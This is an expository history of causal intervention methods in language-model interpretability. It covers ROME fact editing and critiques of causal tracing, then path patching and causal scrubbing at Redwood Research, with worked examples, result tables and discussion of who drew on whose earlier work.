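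$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The vector Λ is proportional to the difference between v\*, the value the layer should return for the key k\*, and the value it returns now. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ multiplied by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, which is small if k has little in common with k\*. The researchers computed k\* by averaging over 50 short texts that end in the subject's name. They found v\* by searching for an MLP output that made the model give the new answer.

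Meng et al. tested ROME by editing GPT-2 XL to accept each of 7,500 false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. For related subjects that should not change, such as the Louvre, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 74.1% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary retraining of one layer did about as well on paraphrases (87.9%) but reduced the figure for related subjects to 40.4%.

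The result attracted attention beyond academic language research. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the paper one of the most influential in "prosaic alignment", the branch of AI safety that works with existing kinds of AI systems. According to the post, many people in that community were surprised by ROME's limitations.

### Does the trace show where to edit?

Peter Hase, a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina, and three colleagues tested the link between tracing and editing for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, restoring five MLP layers at once, and used ROME to edit each fact at several layers. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a choice based on average traces, but for many facts the strongest effects were in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

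Edits did not generally work better where tracing effects were larger, as would be expected if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues' conclusion does not depend on ROME's high success rate, which leaves little variance for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mostly its failure there. But they also tested three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more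 than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task resembled causal tracing, with the model learning to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

They suggested that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. If so, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng's group had already hypothesized something similar in the February preprint, that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. That would explain why editing one middle layer works for a fact stored in another, but not why it works for facts stored outside the middle layers.

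Hase's group thanks Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions, but the two do not appear to have published a separate reply. Despite the objection, part of the original finding still holds. A trace can show which activations carry a fact during a run, and ROME works better on average when it targets the last token of the subject. But a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

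### Noise or another landmark

The choice of noise affected the traces. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with swapped tokens, such as "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower". They assembled 145 pairs of equal-length factual prompts and restored MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. With windows of five layers, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that hardly stood out with swapped tokens. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

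Restoring a window of several layers together also exaggerated the peak effect. When the input was corrupted with noise, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as when the effects of restoring the same layers one by one were added up. A window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, or the layers may together produce a result that none can produce alone. In either case, the effect should be attributed to the whole window, not to the layer at its centre.

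Even the importance of the last subject token depended on the measure. Zhang and Nanda compared its total effect with that of the middle subject tokens, using both probability and the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the correct answer's score minus a wrong answer's.

| Corruption | Last subject token relative to middle tokens, by probability | By logit difference |
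|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped tokens | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens mattered more than the last one. The last token mattered more in the other three combinations, as Meng's group had claimed, but by very different margins.

The choice of corruption also affected which attention heads appeared to matter. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 45. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, replacing the last two digits of the first year identified three helpful heads, and adding noise to those digits identified seven. Only two heads were identified by both methods. All three heads identified by replacing the digits had also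 appeared in earlier studies that used more elaborate methods.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal workings because the model never encountered such inputs in training. They tested this on a task where GPT-2 small has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On normal prompts, the heads that copy the correct name gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. When noise corrupted the second "John", they split their attention almost evenly, giving 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. When the researchers instead changed the second "John" to "Mary", the heads attended as strongly as before, but to "John", the right answer to the altered sentence.

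The researchers then restored a group of heads that determine where the name-copying heads attend. This recovered the model's full preference for the correct name after a swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is normal), but only 0.49 after noise. The noise had evidently damaged more than the information they meant to remove.

Noise does not always exaggerate the peaks, however. When GPT-J added and subtracted numbers, swapping tokens produced peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. Zhang and Nanda explicitly declined to call the original results illusory. They recommended swapping tokens wherever suitable pairs exist and using noise only otherwise. This meant returning to the kind of paired inputs that Vig and colleagues had used in 2020.

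Later researchers mostly followed that advice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that noise is no longer commonly used, partly because the results are sensitive to its strength. With slightly less noise than Meng's group used, the model may still give the right answer, so there is nothing to restore.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, repeated causal tracing with another substitute for noise. They replaced the subject with a constant chosen to harm the model's predictions as little as possible, so any remaining damage should come from the missing information. Their traces were more precise than those made with noise. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 individually had average effects above 8% at the last token of the prompt. Meng's group had found the effects of single attention layers negligible, and may have needed ten-layer windows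 partly because they used noise.

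## Path patching at Redwood Research, 2022 to 2023

In November 2022 Redwood Research published path patching, a method that measures effects along particular paths through a transformer. Redwood's researchers belonged to the alignment community, whose members came to interpretability out of concern about the safety of advanced AI and often published on forums and websites instead of at academic venues. By then the community had already developed its own interventions.

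### Splitting a transformer into paths

Much of this earlier work came from Chris Olah and colleagues, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. At OpenAI they tried to reverse-engineer the image classifier InceptionV1 by working out what its neurons respond to and how they connect. They used the term "circuit" for a group of connected parts that performs a recognizable function.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out to do the same for language models at Anthropic. They began with very small transformers that had attention heads but no MLP layers. Because each head only adds to the residual stream, they could multiply the model out into separate routes. For a model with one layer, leaving out the rescaling step,

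$$\text{logits} = W_U\Bigl(x + \sum_h h(x)\Bigr) = W_U x + \sum_h W_U h(x),$$

where x is the stream before the first layer, h(x) the output of head h, and W_U the matrix that converts the stream into logits. The first term is the direct path from the input to the output, and every other term is a path through one head. A model with two layers also has paths that run through one head and then another.

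The researchers wanted to know whether these two-head paths mattered. They couldn't simply set such a path to zero, because no single activation corresponds to it. Instead they ran the model several times on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save every head's attention weights.
2. Run it again with those weights forced. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the output.
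3. Run it again with the same weights, adding the outputs saved in step 2. The result includes the paths through one head. Save the new outputs.
4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3. The result now includes the paths through two heads.

The improvement in the model's predictions from one run to the next shows how much the longer paths contribute. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the two-head paths contributed little. Their earlier procedure resembles path patching in that it isolates paths by rerunning the network with some activations held at saved values. Because the saved values came from the same text, however, the procedure can show how much a path contributes but not which information it carries.

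Heads can also influence where later heads attend. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each available position, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. It then copies information from those positions in a third vector, the value. An earlier head can alter any of these vectors. Elhage and colleagues found that pairs of heads use this influence to continue repeated text. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model should continue with "athan". One head records at each position which token came before it. A head in the next layer, which they called an induction head, uses these records as keys to find the token that followed the earlier "N", and copies it.

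### Knocking out induction heads

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. In their small models, they removed each attention head in turn at many stages of training, performing more than 50,000 ablations in total.

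Most of their reported results come from a variant that again takes two runs. In the first run, they saved all the attention weights. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and kept the other heads' attention weights at their saved values, so removing the head could change what later heads copied but not where they attended. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models with MLP layers, and the researchers ran no ablations on their large models.

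Olsson and colleagues compared these ablations to experiments in which geneticists knock out a gene. Their 51 references include Vig's 2019 paper on visualizing attention, but nothing on mediation analysis or interchange interventions, both of which had been public for nearly two years. The two Anthropic papers drew on academic studies of attention, which Elhage and colleagues acknowledge at length, but the later paper shows no sign of drawing on academic causal methods. The Anthropic and academic researchers did have some contact. Olsson and colleagues thank Percy Liang of Stanford, whose work on probes the academic groups cite, and Elhage and colleagues thank Peter Hase, who later tested causal tracing.

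Both Anthropic papers thank Redwood's Buck Shlegeris and Nate Thomas, and the second includes a comment by Adam Scherlis of Redwood, who wrote that Redwood's interpretability work was "inspired in part by Anthropic's work". Scherlis also described an experiment in which Redwood replaced a head's attention scores with idealized ones. When they made a previous-token head attend to exactly the previous token, the model kept 99% of the benefit it normally got from that head. A simple rule for an induction head preserved about 65% of that head's benefit, and allowing the rule to match two tokens in a row added another 10%. Redwood was thus testing explanations by intervention in early 2022, though with values the researchers had made up instead of values from another input.

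### Path patching step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". All five authors worked at Redwood, and Jacob Steinhardt was also at the University of California, Berkeley. They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and return the other.

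Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated one. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Path patching needs two inputs. The original prompt is the one about Mary and John. The new prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names, for instance "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", so no name repeats and there is no obvious answer. The researcher also chooses a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The method then takes four runs:

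1. Run the model on the new prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the new prompt. Freeze every other head at its output from the original prompt, but recompute the MLP layers and the rescaling steps. Save the values that the receivers would take.
4. Run it on the original prompt a last time, with the receivers set to the values saved in step 3. Recompute everything after them as usual and measure the logit difference.

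Path patching differs from ordinary activation patching because it freezes the heads in step 3. Suppose the sender outputs 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the new one, a later head triples the sender's output, and the model's score is the sum of both outputs. The original score is 2 + 6 = 8. Ordinary patching changes both terms and gives 5 + 15 = 20. If we freeze the later head at 6, the score is 5 + 6 = 11, so the direct route accounts for 3 points of the 12-point increase. If we make the later head the receiver instead, only its input changes, and the score is 2 + 15 = 17.

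The signal can pass through any number of MLP layers between the sender and the receivers, because step 3 recomputes those layers, but it cannot pass through another head. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### Working back from the answer

The researchers started with the final residual stream as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Replacing head 6 or 9 of layer 9, or head 0 of layer 10, greatly reduced the logit difference. On average, these heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose scores the output raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

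They then used the queries of these three heads as receivers to find the heads that influence where the three attend. They found four more heads and traced the inputs to those in the same way, eventually identifying 26 heads of seven types.

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
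| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" at the end of the prompt and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" but lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

To the researchers' surprise, removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. Path patching on the intact model had not shown these backup heads to be important, so the researchers repeated the search after removing the name movers and chose the eight with the strongest direct effect.

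They also wanted to know what the S-inhibition heads' signal contains. It might identify the repeated name or point to the place where that name first occurs. They used ordinary activation patching to replace the outputs of all four heads together with outputs from prompts that varied one or both of these properties. The table gives prompts of each kind for our example, and the average logit difference in favour of the original prompt's correct name.

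| Source of the replaced outputs | Repeated name | Place of its first occurrence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Tom …, Tom gave | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Other name | Original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | Original | Other place | −0.99 |
| Alice and Tom …, Alice gave | Unrelated | Other place | −1.96 |
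| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Other name | Other place | −3.16 |

In the fourth row the heads still receive the right name, but the model now gives "John" the higher logit, so the place matters more than the name. The formula 2.31p + 0.99n approximates all six results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference, where p is 1 for the original place and −1 for the other, and n is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name.

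This experiment is very close to an interchange intervention, except that Wang and colleagues reported average effects instead of counting how often the results matched an algorithm's predictions.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads explain the behaviour by removing other heads with mean ablation. They averaged each head's activations over prompts with three different names, separately for each sentence template, so the averages kept the grammar but contained no information about a repeated name. Averages over the normal prompts would still have given later heads the information that some name was repeated.

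F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit C, with all heads outside the circuit removed.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model. The model's score, F(M), was 3.56, and the circuit's score, F(C), was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's score.

That isn't enough, because a model may contain two separate mechanisms for the same job. A circuit containing only one of them would still be faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are missing from both. For every subset K of the circuit,

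$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where the backslash means "without". The researchers couldn't try every subset. When they removed heads at random or a whole type at once, the gaps were small. When they chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model can evidently use components that the circuit lacks, and the researchers could not interpret most of the sets of heads that revealed this.

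Minimality requires every head in the circuit to be useful. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that also removing this head would clearly change the result. Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, a low threshold that some heads only slightly exceeded.

A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that the first test, faithfulness, can establish little on its own. The simpler circuit had 13 heads and left out the backup heads, the negative heads and three of the weaker detectors of repetition. It fell short of the whole model by only 0.1, closer than the larger circuit came, so by faithfulness alone it would have been the better explanation. It did worse than the larger circuit when heads were removed at random or by type, but the adversarial search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

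The circuit also covers only attention heads. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed any one MLP layer after the first, but not when they removed all of those layers together. They left the MLP layers' role for later work.

Their account did help them find prompts that fool the model. Since GPT-2 small relies on repetition, they repeated the correct name too, inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they could have found these prompts without the circuit.

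These scores are all averages, which can hide failures. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) describes running GPT-2 small on all nine million prompts that fit one ordering of the names in the original templates. The model failed for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa.

Even so, following a behaviour from the output back through several layers of heads was new. *Circuit Discovery*, a course page from David Bau's research group, places the shift from studying separate components to studying entire circuits in 2022 and includes this work among its examples. The credit means more because Bau is a co-author of causal tracing.

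### Where path patching came from

In the first version of their November 2022 preprint, Wang and colleagues write that path patching "generalizes" Vig and colleagues' application of causal mediation analysis to language models. They cite Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper on causal abstraction and Meng and colleagues' paper on causal tracing only in a list of works on understanding the algorithms inside models.

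Redwood therefore knew of all three academic lines of work by the time it published path patching, so this evidence does not support calling the method a separate invention. It is still unclear whether the researchers started from mediation analysis or recognized the connection after they had the method.

Some of their wording suggests that ideas from mediation analysis shaped the design of path patching. They explain that they designed it to distinguish a head's direct effect from its indirect effect, the two quantities Vig and colleagues had measured. However, this explanation may not reflect how they thought at the time.

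The method looks more like Anthropic's work. It treats queries, keys and values as separate receivers, which correspond to the three ways Elhage and colleagues had described one head influencing another. They had also isolated routes by freezing some activations and rerunning the model. Neel Nanda, who had helped to write both Anthropic papers, gave feedback on the Redwood one. Wang and colleagues cite neither Pearl nor the 2005 paper on path-specific effects by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which Vig and colleagues had recommended in their April 2020 preprint. If Wang and colleagues had set out to extend mediation analysis to paths, they would probably have found at least one of these.

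The word "generalizes" describes how two methods relate mathematically. Authors can discover such a relation long after they have developed their own version, so the word doesn't establish whether one method was derived from the other.

The surviving dates don't show that the idea came before the citation, though it could have. Wang and colleagues consulted one of their online references on 15 September 2022, so they were already assembling the bibliography more than six weeks before the preprint. At least one other version of the paper existed, since their abstract for a NeurIPS workshop and the ICLR 2023 listing for *Interpretability in the Wild* both give 28 heads instead of 26. If the workshop abstract belongs to an earlier draft, that draft's references could show whether the sentence about Vig and colleagues was a late addition, which the abstract alone doesn't reveal.

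On balance, path patching best fits the grade of development with knowledge of the other work. The restriction to paths most likely came from Anthropic's mathematics. The basic operation of copying an activation from another input is less likely to have been developed independently, because academic groups had already published it several times. Wang and colleagues use the term "activation patching" without a citation, but they don't present it as their invention.

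### Copying the graph into a tree

The 2022 version of path patching handles one sender and a chosen set of receivers at a time. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (April 2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and two colleagues extended it to any set of paths from input to output. All four worked at Redwood, and they credited Wang and colleagues with introducing the method, so their version derives directly from the 2022 one.

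The Redwood researchers changed a path they believed to be important and looked for a large effect. They also ran the reverse experiment, in which they changed every path they believed to be unimportant and checked that the output stayed the same.

The difficulty is that paths share parts. In their example, a network with two layers computes

$$A(x) = f_0(x) + x, \qquad G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x).$$

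The output of f₀ reaches the end both directly and through f₁. If a researcher replaces it, both paths change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore copy every part whose output goes to more than one place, so that each destination has a copy of its own. They repeat this until the graph is a tree, in which every path starts from its own copy of the input. They call the operation Treeify. The network becomes

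$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0,$$

with one input for each of its four paths. If all four inputs are equal, it gives the same output as the original network. A hypothesis H is a list of important paths. To test it, the researcher gives those paths the normal or reference input x_r and all the others a second, counterfactual input x_c, and the result is G_H(x_r, x_c).

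Let f₀ double its input and f₁ square it, and let the reference input be 1 and the counterfactual input 2. The network returns 3² + 3 = 12 for the reference input and 6² + 6 = 42 for the counterfactual. To test the claim that the path through f₀ and then f₁ is unimportant, we set x₃ to 2 and leave the other inputs at 1. The output is (4 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 28. If the claim were true, the output would still be 12, so the unexplained effect is 28 − 12 = 16. To test the same claim about the path that bypasses both functions, we set only x₀ to 2. The output is 9 + 2 + 2 = 13, so the unexplained effect is 1.

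Over many pairs of inputs, the average unexplained effect (AUE) is

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c)}\bigl[\delta\bigl(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where δ measures how much two outputs differ. To turn this into a share, the researchers divide it by the average total effect (ATE), the change when all paths receive the counterfactual input:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}}{\mathrm{ATE}}.$$

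In the example, the total effect is 42 − 12 = 30. The first claim explains 1 − 16/30, or 47%, and the second explains 97%. The share explained can be negative if a hypothesis is worse than the claim that no path matters.

The measure compares outputs for each example before averaging, so an increase on one example cannot cancel a decrease on another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the 2022 faithfulness test by Wang and colleagues allows such cancellation because it averages before comparing.

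The number of paths through a network grows exponentially with its depth. The researchers kept the calculation manageable by giving all unimportant paths the same counterfactual input, which lets a computer calculate repeated parts only once. Using the same input also avoids mixing many unrelated inputs in a way the network would not normally encounter.

### How much of induction the simple story explains

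Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied their measure to the standard account of induction heads. They used a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers, and tested it on 100,000 passages of web text. They identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. Their baseline was the claim that no path through the two induction heads matters.

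The initial hypothesis followed the minimal version of the account by Elhage and colleagues. The queries and values of the induction heads depend only on the token at their own position, and the keys depend only on the previous-token head. This explained 28.2% of the heads' effect. The researchers then added paths in three rounds:

| Hypothesis | What it adds | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
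| Initial | Nothing | 28.2% |
| Positional | First-layer heads may also process the token at the position where they write | 48.6% |
| Long | Keys and queries may use several recent tokens, for matches longer than one token | 55.2% |
| Final | Keys of one induction head may also use the token at their own position | 73.5% |

Scherlis had already reported the long matches in 2022. Elhage and colleagues had also since corrected a software error in their analysis. Their corrected diagram showed that two of their induction heads relied on a head attending to the last several tokens as well as on the previous-token head.

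The researchers made the last addition after looking at the individual words on which the third hypothesis failed. Many were names that had already appeared in the passage. One of the two heads also seemed to raise the probability of earlier words that tend to recur, whatever came before them, a behavior the researchers called parroting. They checked this on two subsets of the text and reported that the third hypothesis explained about 76% of that head's effect where induction helps, but only 46% where repeating an uncommon earlier word helps.

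The standard account was therefore right about a mechanism but left out much of what the heads do, even in a model this small. The final hypothesis still misses over a quarter of the effect, and some of its improvement came simply from allowing more paths. A hypothesis that allows every path scores 100% without explaining anything.

A high score doesn't prove that a hypothesis includes everything relevant, either. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that contains a majority would explain 100% of the behaviour, because the remaining votes could not change the outcome. The faithfulness test has the same weakness. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe their measure as a test of sufficiency, not completeness.

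### Pearl's path-specific effects and causal tracing

The 2023 paper connects path patching to Pearl's work, which Wang and colleagues had not done. In Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues summarize it, a change in the input travels only along selected paths, while all others continue to receive the reference value. In path patching, the selected paths are those hypothesized to be unimportant, and the change replaces x_r with x_c, so the output is exactly G_H(x_r, x_c). Pearl's definition concerns probability distributions, whereas path patching gives a single result for each pair of inputs. If the unimportant paths are all those through one component, the effect is the natural indirect effect that Vig and colleagues had measured.

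Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also describe causal tracing as a special case of path patching in which the counterfactual input is the reference input with noise added. When Meng and colleagues restored one activation in a noisy run, they in effect tested the claim that only paths through that activation matter.

The Redwood researchers compared noise with an ordinary second input on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small usually continues with another number. They either added noise to the number or replaced it with a different one, and passed the change through one attention head at a time. Noise through head 6 of layer 5 lowered the probability of a numerical answer from 88.1% to 82.5%, while a different number left it at 88.0%. A second head, in layer 6, behaved similarly. The researchers suggested that these heads recognize that there is a number before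 the hyphen, whatever its value, and that noise disrupts this recognition while a different number does not. Which heads appear important therefore depends on whether researchers are studying how the model detects a number or how it uses the number's size.

Unlike the 2022 paper, this one discusses the academic work in detail, including the mediation studies by Vig's and Finlayson's groups and both early Stanford papers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues observe that Vig's group and the Stanford group intervened on the parts they thought important and held the rest fixed, while Redwood did the opposite. The reversal predates this paper. Its lead author had also worked on causal scrubbing, which Redwood published in December 2022, and path patching is a simpler special case of that method.

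## Causal scrubbing and the argument over rediscovery, 2022 to 2023

Path patching measures how much particular routes through a network matter. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing at about the same time, and it also tests what information travels along those routes. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft from November 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues complained that interpretability researchers invented a new check for every explanation and then judged for themselves how good the explanation was. They wanted a procedure that could take almost any explanation, derive the right tests mechanically and return a score.

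The eight researchers published the final version on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, in December. By then the Stanford group had been using interchange interventions to compare networks with proposed algorithms for more than two years. Redwood's post did not mention that work, and an argument followed about whether alignment researchers were reinventing what academics had already done.

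### Turning an explanation into a graph

To test an explanation, a researcher first writes it down in three parts. G is a graph of the model's calculation, with a node for each step and arrows from each step to the steps that use its result. I, the interpretation, is a smaller graph that a person can understand. The correspondence c assigns every node of I to its own node of G, and wherever I has an arrow, G must have one between the matching nodes. The researcher hypothesizes that any node of G without a match in I doesn't matter for the behaviour under study.

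In Chan and colleagues' example, a model reads three numbers and predicts whether a label is true or false. Steps A, B and C process the numbers, and D combines the results. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second number does, and D checks whether at least one of them does. Under this hypothesis, the third number and step C are irrelevant.

This hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. First, the researcher may replace an activation with its value on any input that gives the same result in the interpretation. For example, A's activations on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable because the first number exceeds 3 in both. D's should be too, because at least one check succeeds on each input. B's are not, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input. Second, the researcher may replace anything irrelevant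 with its value on any input. This applies to C, and to the second and third numbers where they feed into A.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can in a single run. It works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". At least one check succeeds on it, so pick another random input for which that is also the case, say (8, 0, 4), to determine what D should receive.
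2. On (8, 0, 4) the first check succeeds and the second fails. For A, pick a random input whose first number exceeds 3, say (4, 1, 9). For B, pick one whose second number does not exceed 3, say (2, 3, 6). For C, pick any input.
3. Compute A with 4 as its first number and the other two numbers from yet another random input. Compute B in the same way, with 3 as its second number.
4. Compute D from these values of A, B and C, and compare the model's prediction with the original label.

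If the hypothesis is right, the model still predicts "true", although hardly anything from the reference input is left. If A actually checks whether the first number exceeds 5, it now outputs "false", as B does, and the model gets the answer wrong. The researcher repeats the procedure many times and averages the model's loss, a measure of error that is especially high for confident mistakes.

All the irrelevant inputs to a given step come from the same random input. Otherwise, the score would depend on whether the researcher drew a layer of attention heads as one node or as several. Researchers may redraw G in any way that leaves its output unchanged, for example by separating one part of a head's output from the rest. Chan and colleagues considered this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

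Causal scrubbing uses random replacements rather than zero or mean ablation because a value from a random input stays within the component's usual range but is unrelated to the current input.

### Testing a parenthesis checker

The December version of Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reports a test on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classifies random strings with 99.99% accuracy. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and each closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one. The string "())(" meets the first condition but not the second.

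The researchers had already studied this model by other means. They believed that two heads compared the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and that a third head checked the nesting. To score a hypothesis, they calculated how much of the model's performance survived scrubbing:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

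L_model is the normal loss and L_random the loss after shuffling the model's answers among the strings.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal model) | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Answers unrelated to the strings | 4.30 | 0% |
| Two heads compare the numbers, one checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
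| As above, with details of how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| As above, with details of how the nesting head works instead | 0.68 | 84% |
| As above, with both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more detailed because more detail permits more replacements. The test of the last hypothesis mixes up to 51 different inputs in a single run. That hypothesis scored 72%, which means the researchers could explain most of the model's behaviour in outline but had some of the details wrong.

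The percentages make the hypotheses look better than they are. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573. By the formula above, it would recover 87%, more than the two hypotheses at the bottom of the table. One of the researchers pointed out in a comment that the most detailed hypothesis did worse than such a program, and regretted leaving the comparison out. The researcher still thought the result was meaningful, because a scrubbed model remains very confident and each mistake therefore adds a lot to its loss. Adjusting its confidence would probably make it considerably better than the constant guess.

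The team also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. The simplest version recovered 35% of the loss on text where induction was likely to help, and a version with several more routes recovered 86%. As with the parentheses, it is unclear how good 86% is. One of the researchers later commented on the post that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers.

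A wrong hypothesis can also get a high score. If two properties almost always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects. In the parenthesis experiment, the 88% for the first hypothesis did not reveal that the two heads were also checking the first character. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs whose workings they knew. They found that it accurately identified correct hypotheses and measured how wrong others were, but that it also had limitations.

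Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later judged its main contribution to be the negative result that existing explanations were much less complete than people thought. This result led Redwood to give up interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but few others had adopted it. Shlegeris suspected this was partly because the score makes researchers' explanations look bad.

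### The sources Redwood named

In their November draft, Chan and colleagues described causal scrubbing as a general form of ablation. They cited Anthropic's experiments on induction heads and Redwood's own study of how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object as earlier examples. They contrasted it with causal tracing, which corrupts everything and then restores the activations that matter. Causal scrubbing keeps the activations that are supposed to matter and replaces the rest with real activations instead of noise.

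The remaining source was outside interpretability. Chan and colleagues wrote that then-unpublished work on "heuristic explanations" at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, had strongly influenced their perspective. A heuristic argument estimates something by treating its parts as random except where there is a known reason not to. The draft links to a post in which the mathematician Terence Tao uses this method to justify the abc conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Such an argument is never final, because someone may point out a pattern that it left out.

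Causal scrubbing applies the same idea to a network by randomizing every activation except for what must stay the same under the hypothesis. Someone who notices a connection missing from the hypothesis can overturn a good score by adding it. The team proposed having an adversary do this systematically, making the hypothesis more specific wherever that changes the result most. ARC's influence probably also explains why the team scored a hypothesis by how much of the average loss it accounts for, while the Stanford group counted correct predictions.

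In their acknowledgements, Chan and colleagues credited the indirect-object work by Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien as a strong inspiration. They also thanked Christiano and Mark Xu for insights on heuristic arguments, and Stephen Casper, among many others, for feedback.

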